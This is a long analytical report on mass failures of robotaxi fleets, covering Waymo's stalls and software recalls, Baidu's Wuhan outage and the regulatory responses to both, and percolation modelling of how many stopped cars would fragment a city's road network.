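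Waymo took six weeks to release even the basic numbers. At a conference on 9 January 2026, a Waymo representative refused to tell the commission how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company gave the figures at the end of the month, after an administrative law judge put the questions in writing. It still treats its regular reports on stoppages as confidential.

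### How a queue for help can stop a fleet

Several experts first suspected that the blackout had disabled mobile networks and cut the cars off from their remote staff. Waymo later said that the staff could reach the cars but had too many requests to answer. The high share of cars that eventually drove on is consistent with this, although it doesn't rule out a lost connection in some places. The safety engineer Phil Koopman likewise told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

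A hypothetical example shows how quickly such an overload can develop. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the road in a blackout, and each stops to ask for help after every 10 minutes of driving. Twelve staff answer the requests, each of which takes 30 seconds, so the team can clear 1,440 an hour. If every request were answered immediately, the fleet would send about 5,700 an hour, four times as many as the team can handle.

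The line grows by about 76 cars a minute at first. Growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests, and the line stops growing when cars join it as fast as staff release them, which is 24 a minute. Each released car then drives for 10 minutes, so 240 cars are moving at any time. Another 12 are getting an answer, and the remaining 748 are waiting. At that rate, a car that joins the back of the line waits about 31 minutes.

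The next table changes only how long a car drives between requests. It ignores random bunching, which would make the waits somewhat uneven.

| Minutes of driving between requests | Vehicles waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Almost none | A few seconds at most |
| 30 | About 270 | 11 minutes |
| 20 | About 510 | 21 minutes |
| 10 | About 750 | 31 minutes |

The team keeps up as long as each car drives for at least 41 minutes between requests. If requests come more often than that, a queue of waiting cars builds up. An operator could therefore run for months with almost no delays and learn little about what would happen if its cars suddenly sent requests several times as often. This limit may partly explain why Waymo's cars coped for about five hours and then got stuck, since they met more dark junctions and sent more requests as the evening went on.

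Doubling the staff from 12 to 24 would help, but about 500 cars would still be waiting, for 10 minutes each. It would take about 48 people to keep all 1,000 cars moving. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the supervisors that the company forecasts demand for assistance and can increase the supply. The blackout shows that it either did not increase the supply enough or did not do so soon enough.

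The numbers in the example are not Waymo's. Two months after the event, Waymo reported having about 70 agents. If all of them had been helping the 829 cars in San Francisco, and the example's other assumptions held, they could have answered the requests almost without delay. In the real event, therefore, the cars must have sent requests more often than every 10 minutes, the requests must have taken longer than 30 seconds to answer, or far fewer than 70 agents must have been free to help. Waymo has not published its request rate or response times, so outsiders cannot tell which of these mattered most.

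The overload required both a shared rule for dark traffic lights and a shared pool of staff. The rule had worked during smaller outages, when only a few cars needed an answer at the same time. Waymo said in its post that it was refining the checks to match its current scale.

### Robotaxis that blocked robotaxis

The simple queue does not account for robotaxis blocking each other on the street. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he was struck by pictures of this happening. Mission Local (2025) also described groups of two to five Waymo cars stalled together at corners across the city.

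Smith suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator handles each vehicle separately. For example, five Waymo cars might be stopped in a line, each with its own request for help. If a staff member spends 30 seconds answering the third car first, it still can't move because two others are in front of it. To clear the line, staff would need to see that the five requests belong to one jam and answer the first car before the others. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, made a similar observation in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), saying that when the first robotaxi in a long line doesn't know what to do, the rest become paperweights.

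Smith also suspects that operators have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are more than staff can handle, which could make delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. He calls this speculation, and also suggests that the cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account supports the idea of an overload but doesn't cover how the company ordered its queue. According to a summary by the SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo said at the March hearing that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems, which fits Smith's suspicion but doesn't prove it.

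Smith also criticizes what the cars did while they waited. He argues that level 3 is arguably a better description than level 4 for a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. For years he has pushed SAE International to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify.

### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

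Three months later, a fleet in China stopped without a blackout. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped on the city's elevated ring roads, which have fast traffic and no traffic lights.

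The usual figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a video by the Chinese outlet The Paper, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The Associated Press attributes a similar figure to the police statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Baidu had hundreds of cars in Wuhan, so 100 would be a large part of the fleet but not necessarily all of it.

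*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic rushing past. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and a 20-minute journey took him nearly two hours.

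Another passenger waited ten minutes, then pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached a person, who told him there was a network fault and he could get out. A third passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times. Police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions online videos showing cars hit from behind. Stopping in the middle lane of a fast road is much more dangerous than stopping at a city junction, so the lack of injuries may be partly luck.

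### What caused the Wuhan stoppage

The police attributed the event to a suspected "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. This is the only official explanation, and it could cover a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's backend or in the connection between them.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. He inferred this from how many cars had stopped at once. Passengers were also told of a network problem, but by an automated voice and customer service staff, who may not have known the cause. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suggested that either trouble with cloud communication or a weakness in the algorithms might have triggered a "safe stop".

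Some Chinese outlets have since stated as fact that the event was a fault in Baidu's cloud system. For example, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report from Phoenix's technology site 凤凰网科技, makes this claim without citing any finding by Baidu or the authorities. The cloud fault therefore remains unconfirmed.

By passengers' accounts, at least one car could still reach customer service through its emergency button, so it had not lost all contact, although the emergency line may use a separate channel. Lu's car could still move to the side once somebody had responded, so it had not lost the ability to drive. Both details fit Zhu's explanation better than a failure of the onboard driving software, but two cars are too few to establish the cause. It would also help to know how many Baidu cars in Wuhan kept driving, and whether they were in particular districts or ran a different software version,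 but Baidu has not published this.

If the cars did lose their connection, that would explain why they all stopped at the same time, but not why they stopped in the middle lane. Zhu thinks the affected cars should have pulled over to the roadside. So the stoppage probably had two causes, a shared event that interrupted the trips and a shared response that left cars in traffic. In San Francisco, too, the power cut would have done much less harm if the waiting cars had left the junctions.

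The city's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. By 5 September, Baidu had not disclosed what caused the fault or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return. Other operators therefore had no official account to help them check whether their fleets had the same weakness.

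### Baidu's return and China's permit freeze

Accounts of the first day differ. Customer service told Wang that the Wuhan service had resumed, but other outlets reported on 1 April that Baidu had suspended it across the city. The suspension lasted for months. Residents saw Apollo Go cars on the streets again from early July, some with safety drivers. At the start of August, the public could again order rides in three districts away from the centre. FintecDaily described a cautious, partial return in September. Riders in one district completed trips normally, while riders in another waited a long time without getting a car.

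The stoppage also affected companies whose cars had kept running. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report published by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to another city. It did not close existing services, and Pony.ai and WeRide said theirs were operating normally. Three government agencies also met officials from the cities with robotaxis and told them to review their safety monitoring.

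Some Chinese cities had started issuing robotaxi permits again by 23 July, after the national review ended in late June, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times. One of the first permits went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen. Momenta announced its own permit, but the accounts of the freeze and its end rely on anonymous sources, and the ministry in charge did not answer Bloomberg's questions about either.

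One company's failure can also restrict its competitors. Pony.ai's cars did not stop in Wuhan, but the freeze still prevented the company from enlarging its fleet. Applying the freeze to the whole industry made some sense, since nobody outside the investigation knew whether the fault was specific to Baidu. But regulators ended the freeze without telling the public what they had learned.

### The cars that ran out of charge in July 2026

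Many Waymo cars stopped together in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. They got stuck in traffic as crowds left through the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge. Some stood still for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the Waymo cars stranded in San Francisco on July 4. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens, and KQED counted more than 30 in the only parking area for the show. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) put the total at around a dozen. These figures may cover different places or times of the evening. None of the counts separates cars that lost power from cars that were only unable to move.

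*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo's employees and the local authorities took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars. One driver was stuck for two hours, and the jam trapped public shuttle buses. Nobody reported injuries from the jam. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*), but Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing traffic even before the fireworks began.

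In this case, the cars were stuck in the same traffic jam. There is no public evidence of a failed backend or a software fault that affected all of them. But the event shows how a joint stop can turn into a cascade. An electric robotaxi uses power for its computers and sensors while it stands still, so a long jam can drain it if it starts with little charge. Once the battery is empty, the car can't move, so remote advice is useless and a crew has to come. In the December blackout, by contrast, most cars could drive away as soon as they got an answer. The stranded car also holds up the vehicles behind it, which drains the other electric cars among them, and the tow truck has to get through the same traffic.

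### California's response

The two San Francisco stoppages led to much questioning but few immediate restrictions. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the December disruption and said its system now alerts staff when cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It said it can also notify cars of a blackout so that they request help less often. Waymo would not say how many extra staff it had hired for emergencies, or promise to connect the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly to its software.

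Waymo and the city disagree about what the blackout means for regulation. In its filing, Waymo argued that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking, because the cars had handled the vast majority of dark traffic lights correctly. SFMTA asked for mandatory emergency plans that operators test with city agencies and that become more demanding as fleets grow. The city has the better argument, because Waymo's success rate measures how individual cars handled individual junctions, while the trouble came from how many cars needed help at once. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, also disputed that the blackout was unusual, telling Axios that California loses power all the time.

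A 2024 state law addresses part of the hotline problem by requiring operators, from 1 July 2026, to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) has also looked at how Waymo protects riders when its operations break down. Waymo filed additional information about these procedures in May at the request of the commission's staff.

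After the July jam, Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that regulating for typical conditions was "no longer enough". He wanted companies to prove before deployment that their cars could cope with large crowds and changing traffic patterns at major events. He had to ask because only the state can impose such requirements in California.

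## What happens when every vehicle has the same driving fault?

A shared driving fault is harder to notice than a fleet that stops in a blackout. It can go undetected for weeks because it causes trouble only when a car meets the situation that triggers it. One car may pass a stopped school bus in Atlanta and another may do the same in Austin three days later, but a witness who sees only one of these incidents may take it for an isolated mistake.

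A shared fault can be hard to notice when its incidents are spread across many vehicles and cities. Suppose 3,000 vehicles each meet a stopped school bus once every 20 school days, and a shared software fault makes them drive past it in one encounter out of 100. The fleet has 150 encounters and 1.5 violations per school day, but each car commits a violation on average only once in 2,000 school days, or about 11 years. If the fleet is divided equally among ten cities, each school district learns of a violation about every seven school days and could easily attribute it to chance, while only the operator can see the incidents from all ten cities together.

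Recall filings are the best public record of these faults. An American company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, even if the repair is only a software update. The company also reports what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. That figure may be small for a badly made part, but Waymo reported 100 percent in its filings on school buses, floods and freeway construction zones.

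### Two crashes with one pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo reported in February 2024 that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

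Nobody was hurt. Waymo began updating its cars on 20 December, finished on 12 January and recalled the earlier software, which had run on 444 vehicles. The later recalls described below don't involve towed vehicles, so the update may have fixed the fault. But pickups towed in this way are rare, so the lack of repeats is weak evidence that it did.

The second car crashed after the first because it had the same software and encountered the same pickup. A fault shared across a fleet can cause repeated crashes while its trigger remains on the road.

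### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo completed, the feature caused cars to drive on too soon after stopping for a school bus only after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. A stopped car could now wrongly conclude that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

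The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called the September incident an "edge case". That description fits how rarely any one car makes the mistake, but it leaves out the shared cause. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and traced it to the software.

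Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company counted 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued, and by late November the Austin school district had documented 19, five of them after Waymo's 5 November letter about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. On 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo by email whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

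An unfinished rollout cannot explain the later cases. Education Week (2026) reported 23 incidents in Austin by January and said violations continued after the December recall. The district had also tried to help Waymo test its software by providing seven school buses for a four-hour session with two Waymo cars, according to an article in the records of the Oregon Legislature. Two or three more violations followed.

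In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The fix may have corrected the fault Waymo described but left other causes in place. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta since May 2025, so the problem there began before the August release. In January 2026, a car passed a bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, a mistake that better software in the car would not necessarily prevent. The update did include other improvements for school buses, and NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

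### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles using the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The fault was in how the system responded to water it had detected, and newer equipment had not removed it.

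The same day, Waymo changed the maps across its whole fleet and added weather-related limits to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. These measures narrowed the cars' operational design domain, but the software could still make the same choice if a car reached deep water. NHTSA noted in its reply to the filing that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and it required an amended report.

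The limits depend on predicting where water will collect, and they did not end the problem. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, still described Waymo as working on a technical fix in November.

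### Closed freeway lanes in spring 2026

Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

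NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible explanations. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which the sensible aim of keeping out of another vehicle's way overrode a more important one. Better sensors alone would not correct this kind of error.

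One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs in May. Police chased it, and it eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again and recalled 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a human. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed an update that made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be inside one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but Bay Area riders were still waiting at the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

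Waymo also enabled remote staff to do more if a car entered a freeway construction zone. Their help can be useful to a car that has slowed or stopped, but it comes too late for the first moments of a mistake at speed. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, raised the problem of delay in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). Given the network delays Waymo reports, a car at 70 miles an hour travels 9 to 16 metres while a request goes to remote staff and the answer comes back, and much further while a person studies the scene.

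### The freeway restriction of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, more than four months after Waymo finished the June update, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which police slow all the traffic behind them. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

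There were other cases. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of Waymo's later recall filings, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with the 13 construction-zone incidents Waymo recorded in 38 days in the spring. The two counts may use different definitions, and comparing them fairly would require the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The June update may therefore have lowered the risk per mile, but it did not remove the problem.

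On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers were present. The order became public six days later. The department will lift it only after Waymo shows that its fixes work, including around emergency vehicles.

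Waymo paused commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the day of the order, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. California has no authority over cars in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but they share the same driving system, so Waymo had good reason to treat a failure near Burlingame as a warning about those cars too.

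Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. In June, it had said that the incidents in a CNN investigation of its cars' dangerous manoeuvres were largely isolated, and Scripps News reported that it pointed to that statement again in November. The lack of collisions matters, but 11 incidents are too few to be reassuring. If they were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a collision in nearly one incursion out of four. Waymo's low overall crash rate doesn't show that its cars are safe in construction zones either, because these zones account for only a small part of the company's driving.

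*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision on 8 May, when a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle.

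Waymo began installing the fix for hand signals in mid-September and finished on 6 November. AutoSpies reports that the recall became public so late partly because Waymo and NHTSA had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. That question matters at crashes and fires, where an officer's gesture may contradict the traffic light and the map.

Hawkins told KJZZ on 23 November that Waymo had already sent its whole fleet an update for the problems that led to the freeway ban. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that only the hand-signal update was complete and the freeway remedy was still in development. At the end of November, AutoSpies also described the freeway fault as unfixed. Waymo's driverless cars were therefore still off the freeways as December approached, with no announced date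 for their return.

### Do fixes spread as fast as faults?

People often reply to these worries that a correction to a shared driving system reaches every car that uses it. When one human driver learns to wait for a school bus, other drivers don't learn it too. Waymo corrected more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than any authority could change the habits of that many human drivers. Waymo owns all of the cars, so there were no individual owners who could ignore the recall or put off a visit to a garage.

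Installation time is only part of the delay. The next table shows the number of days from the first known event to the start and end of each update. It leaves out the flood fault because Waymo's immediate response to that fault was to restrict the cars.

| Fault | First known event | Days until the update began | Days until all affected cars had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed pickup | 11 December 2023 | 9 | 32 |
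| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 44 | 56 |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 66 | 79 |
| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | About 130 | 182 |

In the three later cases, most of the delay came before the first car received the update. Engineers had to notice a pattern, find its cause, and write and test a correction. Unless the operator restricts the fleet in the meantime, every car keeps driving with the fault. Waymo also installs updates gradually, because a bad correction would reach every car too.

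In the school-bus case, the faulty release took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, compared with 12 days for the fix. But while copying software reproduces a fault exactly, the success of a fix depends on how well its engineers understood the problem. Incidents continued after the updates for school buses and construction zones, even though every affected car had received them. The faulty school-bus release was meant as an ordinary improvement to the software's predictions, but it caused problems by changing how an older feature behaved.

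The reply is more convincing for a narrow fault with one cause, such as the one involving the towed pickup. Construction zones vary widely in their signs, cones, lighting and lane layouts, so a correction for one arrangement may fail in another.

As a fleet grows, a partial fix does less to reduce the total number of incidents. The expected number of incidents is the number of vehicles multiplied by how often each one meets the trigger and by the chance that it then makes the mistake. If Waymo grows from about 4,000 cars to the 20,000 it reportedly plans, and each car meets the trigger as often as before, a fix must prevent 80 percent of the mistakes to keep the number of incidents from rising. A fix that prevents 90 percent would halve the number of incidents. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that companies that want to expand need cars that are "magnitudes safer"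 than human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban*).

An operator can restrict its fleet much faster than it can repair the software, because it doesn't need to understand the fault first. Waymo changed its flood limits within a day, and it stopped freeway rides in five areas on the day of California's order. Restrictions work best if the operator can predict where the trigger will occur. Freeways are easy to avoid, but floods are harder to predict, and school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city. Restrictions also affect places where nothing has gone wrong. Riders in Miami lost their freeway trips after three cars entered a construction zone in California.

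## How many stopped vehicles would block a city?

The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco and Wuhan obstructed particular streets and junctions. If enough vehicles stopped at once, no open route across the city would remain. Physicists have used percolation theory to estimate how many vehicles that would take. The theory describes when scattered obstacles join up into a barrier. For example, water gets through porous rock only if a chain of open pores connects one side to the other.

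### When stopped cars close a road

On a road with several lanes, drivers can get past a stopped car by changing lanes. They can also get past ten stopped cars if the cars are far enough apart. But nobody can pass if a car in every lane has stopped at nearly the same point along the road. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, derived a formula for the probability that this happens by chance. They were thinking of hackers who disable many cars at once, but the formula does not depend on why the cars stop:

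P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((LD)^ℓ)

P is the probability that stopped cars close the road, L is the road's length, ℓ is its number of lanes, and D is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The smallest distance between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes at which a third car can still weave between them is s.

The derivation starts with one stopped car in each of two neighbouring lanes, each equally likely to be anywhere along the road. They are more than s apart with probability (1 − s/L)², so they are close enough to block both lanes with probability 1 − (1 − s/L)² = (s/L)(2 − s/L). On a wider road, a set of stopped cars, one from each lane, blocks the way if all ℓ−1 neighbouring pairs are this close, so the formula raises the probability for a pair to the power ℓ−1. Each lane has about LD stopped cars, so there are about (LD)^ℓ possible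 sets, and the road stays open only if none of them blocks it. The formula treats the sets as independent, which isn't strictly true because one car belongs to many sets, but the error is small.

Vivek and colleagues set s at 14 metres, twice the space that a car takes up in dense traffic. On a 1 km road, the probability that two stopped cars in adjacent lanes block both lanes is then about 0.028. With six stopped cars in each lane, a two-lane road has 36 such pairs, so the probability P that the road is blocked is 1 − 0.972^36, or about 0.64. A three-lane road has 216 sets of three cars, one from each lane, but each set blocks the road with a probability of only 0.00077, so P is about 0.15.

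The next table applies the formula to other cases on a road of the same length.

| Stopped cars per km per lane | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.08% | Under 0.01% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 3% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 46% |
| 20 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 97% |

The probability that a multi-lane road is blocked rises steeply with the number of stopped cars, because several have to line up across the road. On a two-lane road with few stopped cars, doubling their number makes a blockage about four times as likely.

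### From one road to Manhattan

Vivek and colleagues tested the formula on a simulated three-lane road. Each simulated car adjusted its speed to the traffic ahead and changed lanes when this helped it and its neighbours. After 100 seconds of normal driving, they froze a random selection of cars. They varied the traffic density from almost empty to bumper-to-bumper, and the share of frozen cars from none to all.

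Traffic halted completely in about 85 percent of the runs and continued slowly in the rest. That figure is not the chance of a halt in a real incident, because in many runs most of the cars had stopped. The outcome depended on the density of stopped cars and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road, as percolation predicts. An ordinary jam, by contrast, builds up gradually as more traffic arrives. The formula matched the frequency of complete halts very closely. The same group had already found the effect in two other traffic models (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017, *Collective behavior and emergent risks*).

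The researchers also used recordings of real drivers on US 101, a freeway in Los Angeles. They picked cars at random, treated them as stopped, and counted how often these cars lined up across all lanes. The formula was again accurate. This supports the assumption that cars spread out fairly randomly along a freeway, but it doesn't test how people would drive around a real blockage. City streets may also differ, because traffic lights gather cars into groups.

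For Manhattan, the researchers took the street network from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. They used the formula to calculate each street's probability of closing from its length and number of lanes, closed streets at random with those probabilities, and checked which intersections were still connected.

With up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small pieces broke off from the main street network. At about 13, the second-largest connected piece was comparable in size to the largest. Vivek and colleagues call this point "city fragmentation" because cars can still move within a piece but not across the city. Above about 20, almost every street was closed.

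The threshold of 13 is about 10 percent of the number of cars that would fill Manhattan's streets bumper to bumper. According to Thomas's *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, it is also about 30 percent of the cars on the road in midday traffic, a share that one of the researchers, Jesse Silverberg, conceded would be hard to hack. A smaller share is enough at rush hour because more cars are on the road. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) puts that share at 20 percent for a total freeze, and 10 percent for traffic so slow that emergency vehicles could not get through quickly.

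More than 95 percent of Manhattan's street network stayed connected when about 2,500 cars or fewer stopped. But in one random case, 2,500 stopped cars closed over 70 percent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

The study also measured access to hospitals and fire stations by counting the intersections that still had an open route to one. Below about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, nearly every intersection had access. Access fell sharply once the city fragmented, and above about 30, only the intersections where a hospital or fire station stood still had it. The measure does not include travel time, so the ambulance that a Waymo car delayed by 40 minutes in the December blackout would count as having full access, since a route existed.

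No real event has come close to the threshold. Vivek and colleagues found that New York has at most about 30 traffic accidents at any one time, far too few to fragment Manhattan.

### How today's fleets compare

San Francisco has 2,148.3 lane-miles (about 3,457 lane-kilometres) of local streets, according to *Pavement Condition of Bay Area Jurisdictions 2022* (2023) from the Metropolitan Transportation Commission (MTC), the region's transport planning agency. A kilometre of four-lane road counts as four lane-kilometres. The figure should still be roughly right, because MTC's *Bay Area Pavement Earns ‘Mid’ Marks* (2025) gives the same regional total as the earlier report, about 44,000 lane-miles.

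Waymo has over 1,200 cars in the Bay Area. Its service area extends to San José (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so many of them are outside San Francisco at any time. If 1,200 cars were all stopped in San Francisco's traffic lanes, there would be 0.35 stopped cars per lane-kilometre, about one thirty-seventh of the Manhattan threshold.

The December blackout affected a smaller area. If that area contained a third of the city's streets, and all 829 Waymo cars that passed through it had stopped at once, the density would have been about 0.72, one eighteenth of the threshold. The real density was lower because the cars were not all there at the same time.

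The next table estimates how many stopped cars it would take for San Francisco to reach the densities in the Manhattan study. These figures are simple arithmetic from MTC's street lengths, not published estimates, and they assume that San Francisco's streets would behave like Manhattan's.

| Effect in the Manhattan study | Stopped cars per lane-km | Stopped cars needed in San Francisco | Multiple of Waymo's Bay Area fleet |
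|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive jams begin | 5 | 17,300 | 14 |
| The city fragments | 13 | 45,000 | 37 |
| Almost every street closes | 20 | 69,000 | 58 |

If all 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly plans to have nationwide stopped in San Francisco, the density would be 5.8, enough for serious jams but less than half the density at which the city would fragment. The fleet would also have to be larger than the table shows, since some cars are always charging or parked, and others would pull over. If 70 percent of a fleet stopped in traffic lanes, 45,000 stopped vehicles would require a fleet of about 64,000.

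A robotaxi company is therefore unlikely to fragment a city by accident at close to present fleet sizes. Privately owned cars could change this, because each of the four largest manufacturers accounts for around 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State, according to Vivek and colleagues. They estimate that disabling one manufacturer's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40 percent chance of fragmenting Manhattan, and disabling two manufacturers' cars would have a more than 95 percent chance, although dividing the cars among separate networks would reduce the risk. If several carmakers licensed the same driving system, it could eventually control a similar share of traffic.

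### Where the cars stop

The formula assumes that each stopped car is equally likely to be anywhere, but a shared cause often makes cars stop in similar places, such as at the traffic lights that went dark in the December blackout. This clustering makes cars more likely to line up across a road.

For example, at 0.35 stopped cars per lane-kilometre, a two-lane road 1 km long has about a 0.3 percent chance of closing. If the same cars were all in one district with a tenth of the city's roads, the density there would be 3.5 per lane-kilometre, and each of those roads would have a 29 percent chance of closing. The share of closed roads across the whole city would rise from 0.3 percent to 2.9 percent, which is still too small to divide the city.

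The Manhattan model also leaves out blockages inside intersections. Vivek and colleagues estimate that including them would add only about one blocked intersection among Manhattan's roughly 10,000. The estimate is reasonable for cars that stop at random points, but not for cars that stop because a traffic light has failed in front of them. A car stopped inside an intersection can also block two streets at once.

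For single-lane streets, the error is in the opposite direction. When ℓ is 1, the formula gives P = 1 for any density above zero, so the model closes every single-lane street in Manhattan as soon as one car stops anywhere in the borough. A better estimate is the chance that at least one stopped car is on a given street, which is 1 − e^(−LD). For a street 100 metres long, this is 3.4 percent at 0.35 stopped cars per lane-kilometre and 73 percent at 13. The model therefore greatly overstates the closure of single-lane streets when few cars have stopped, and overstates it less near the threshold.

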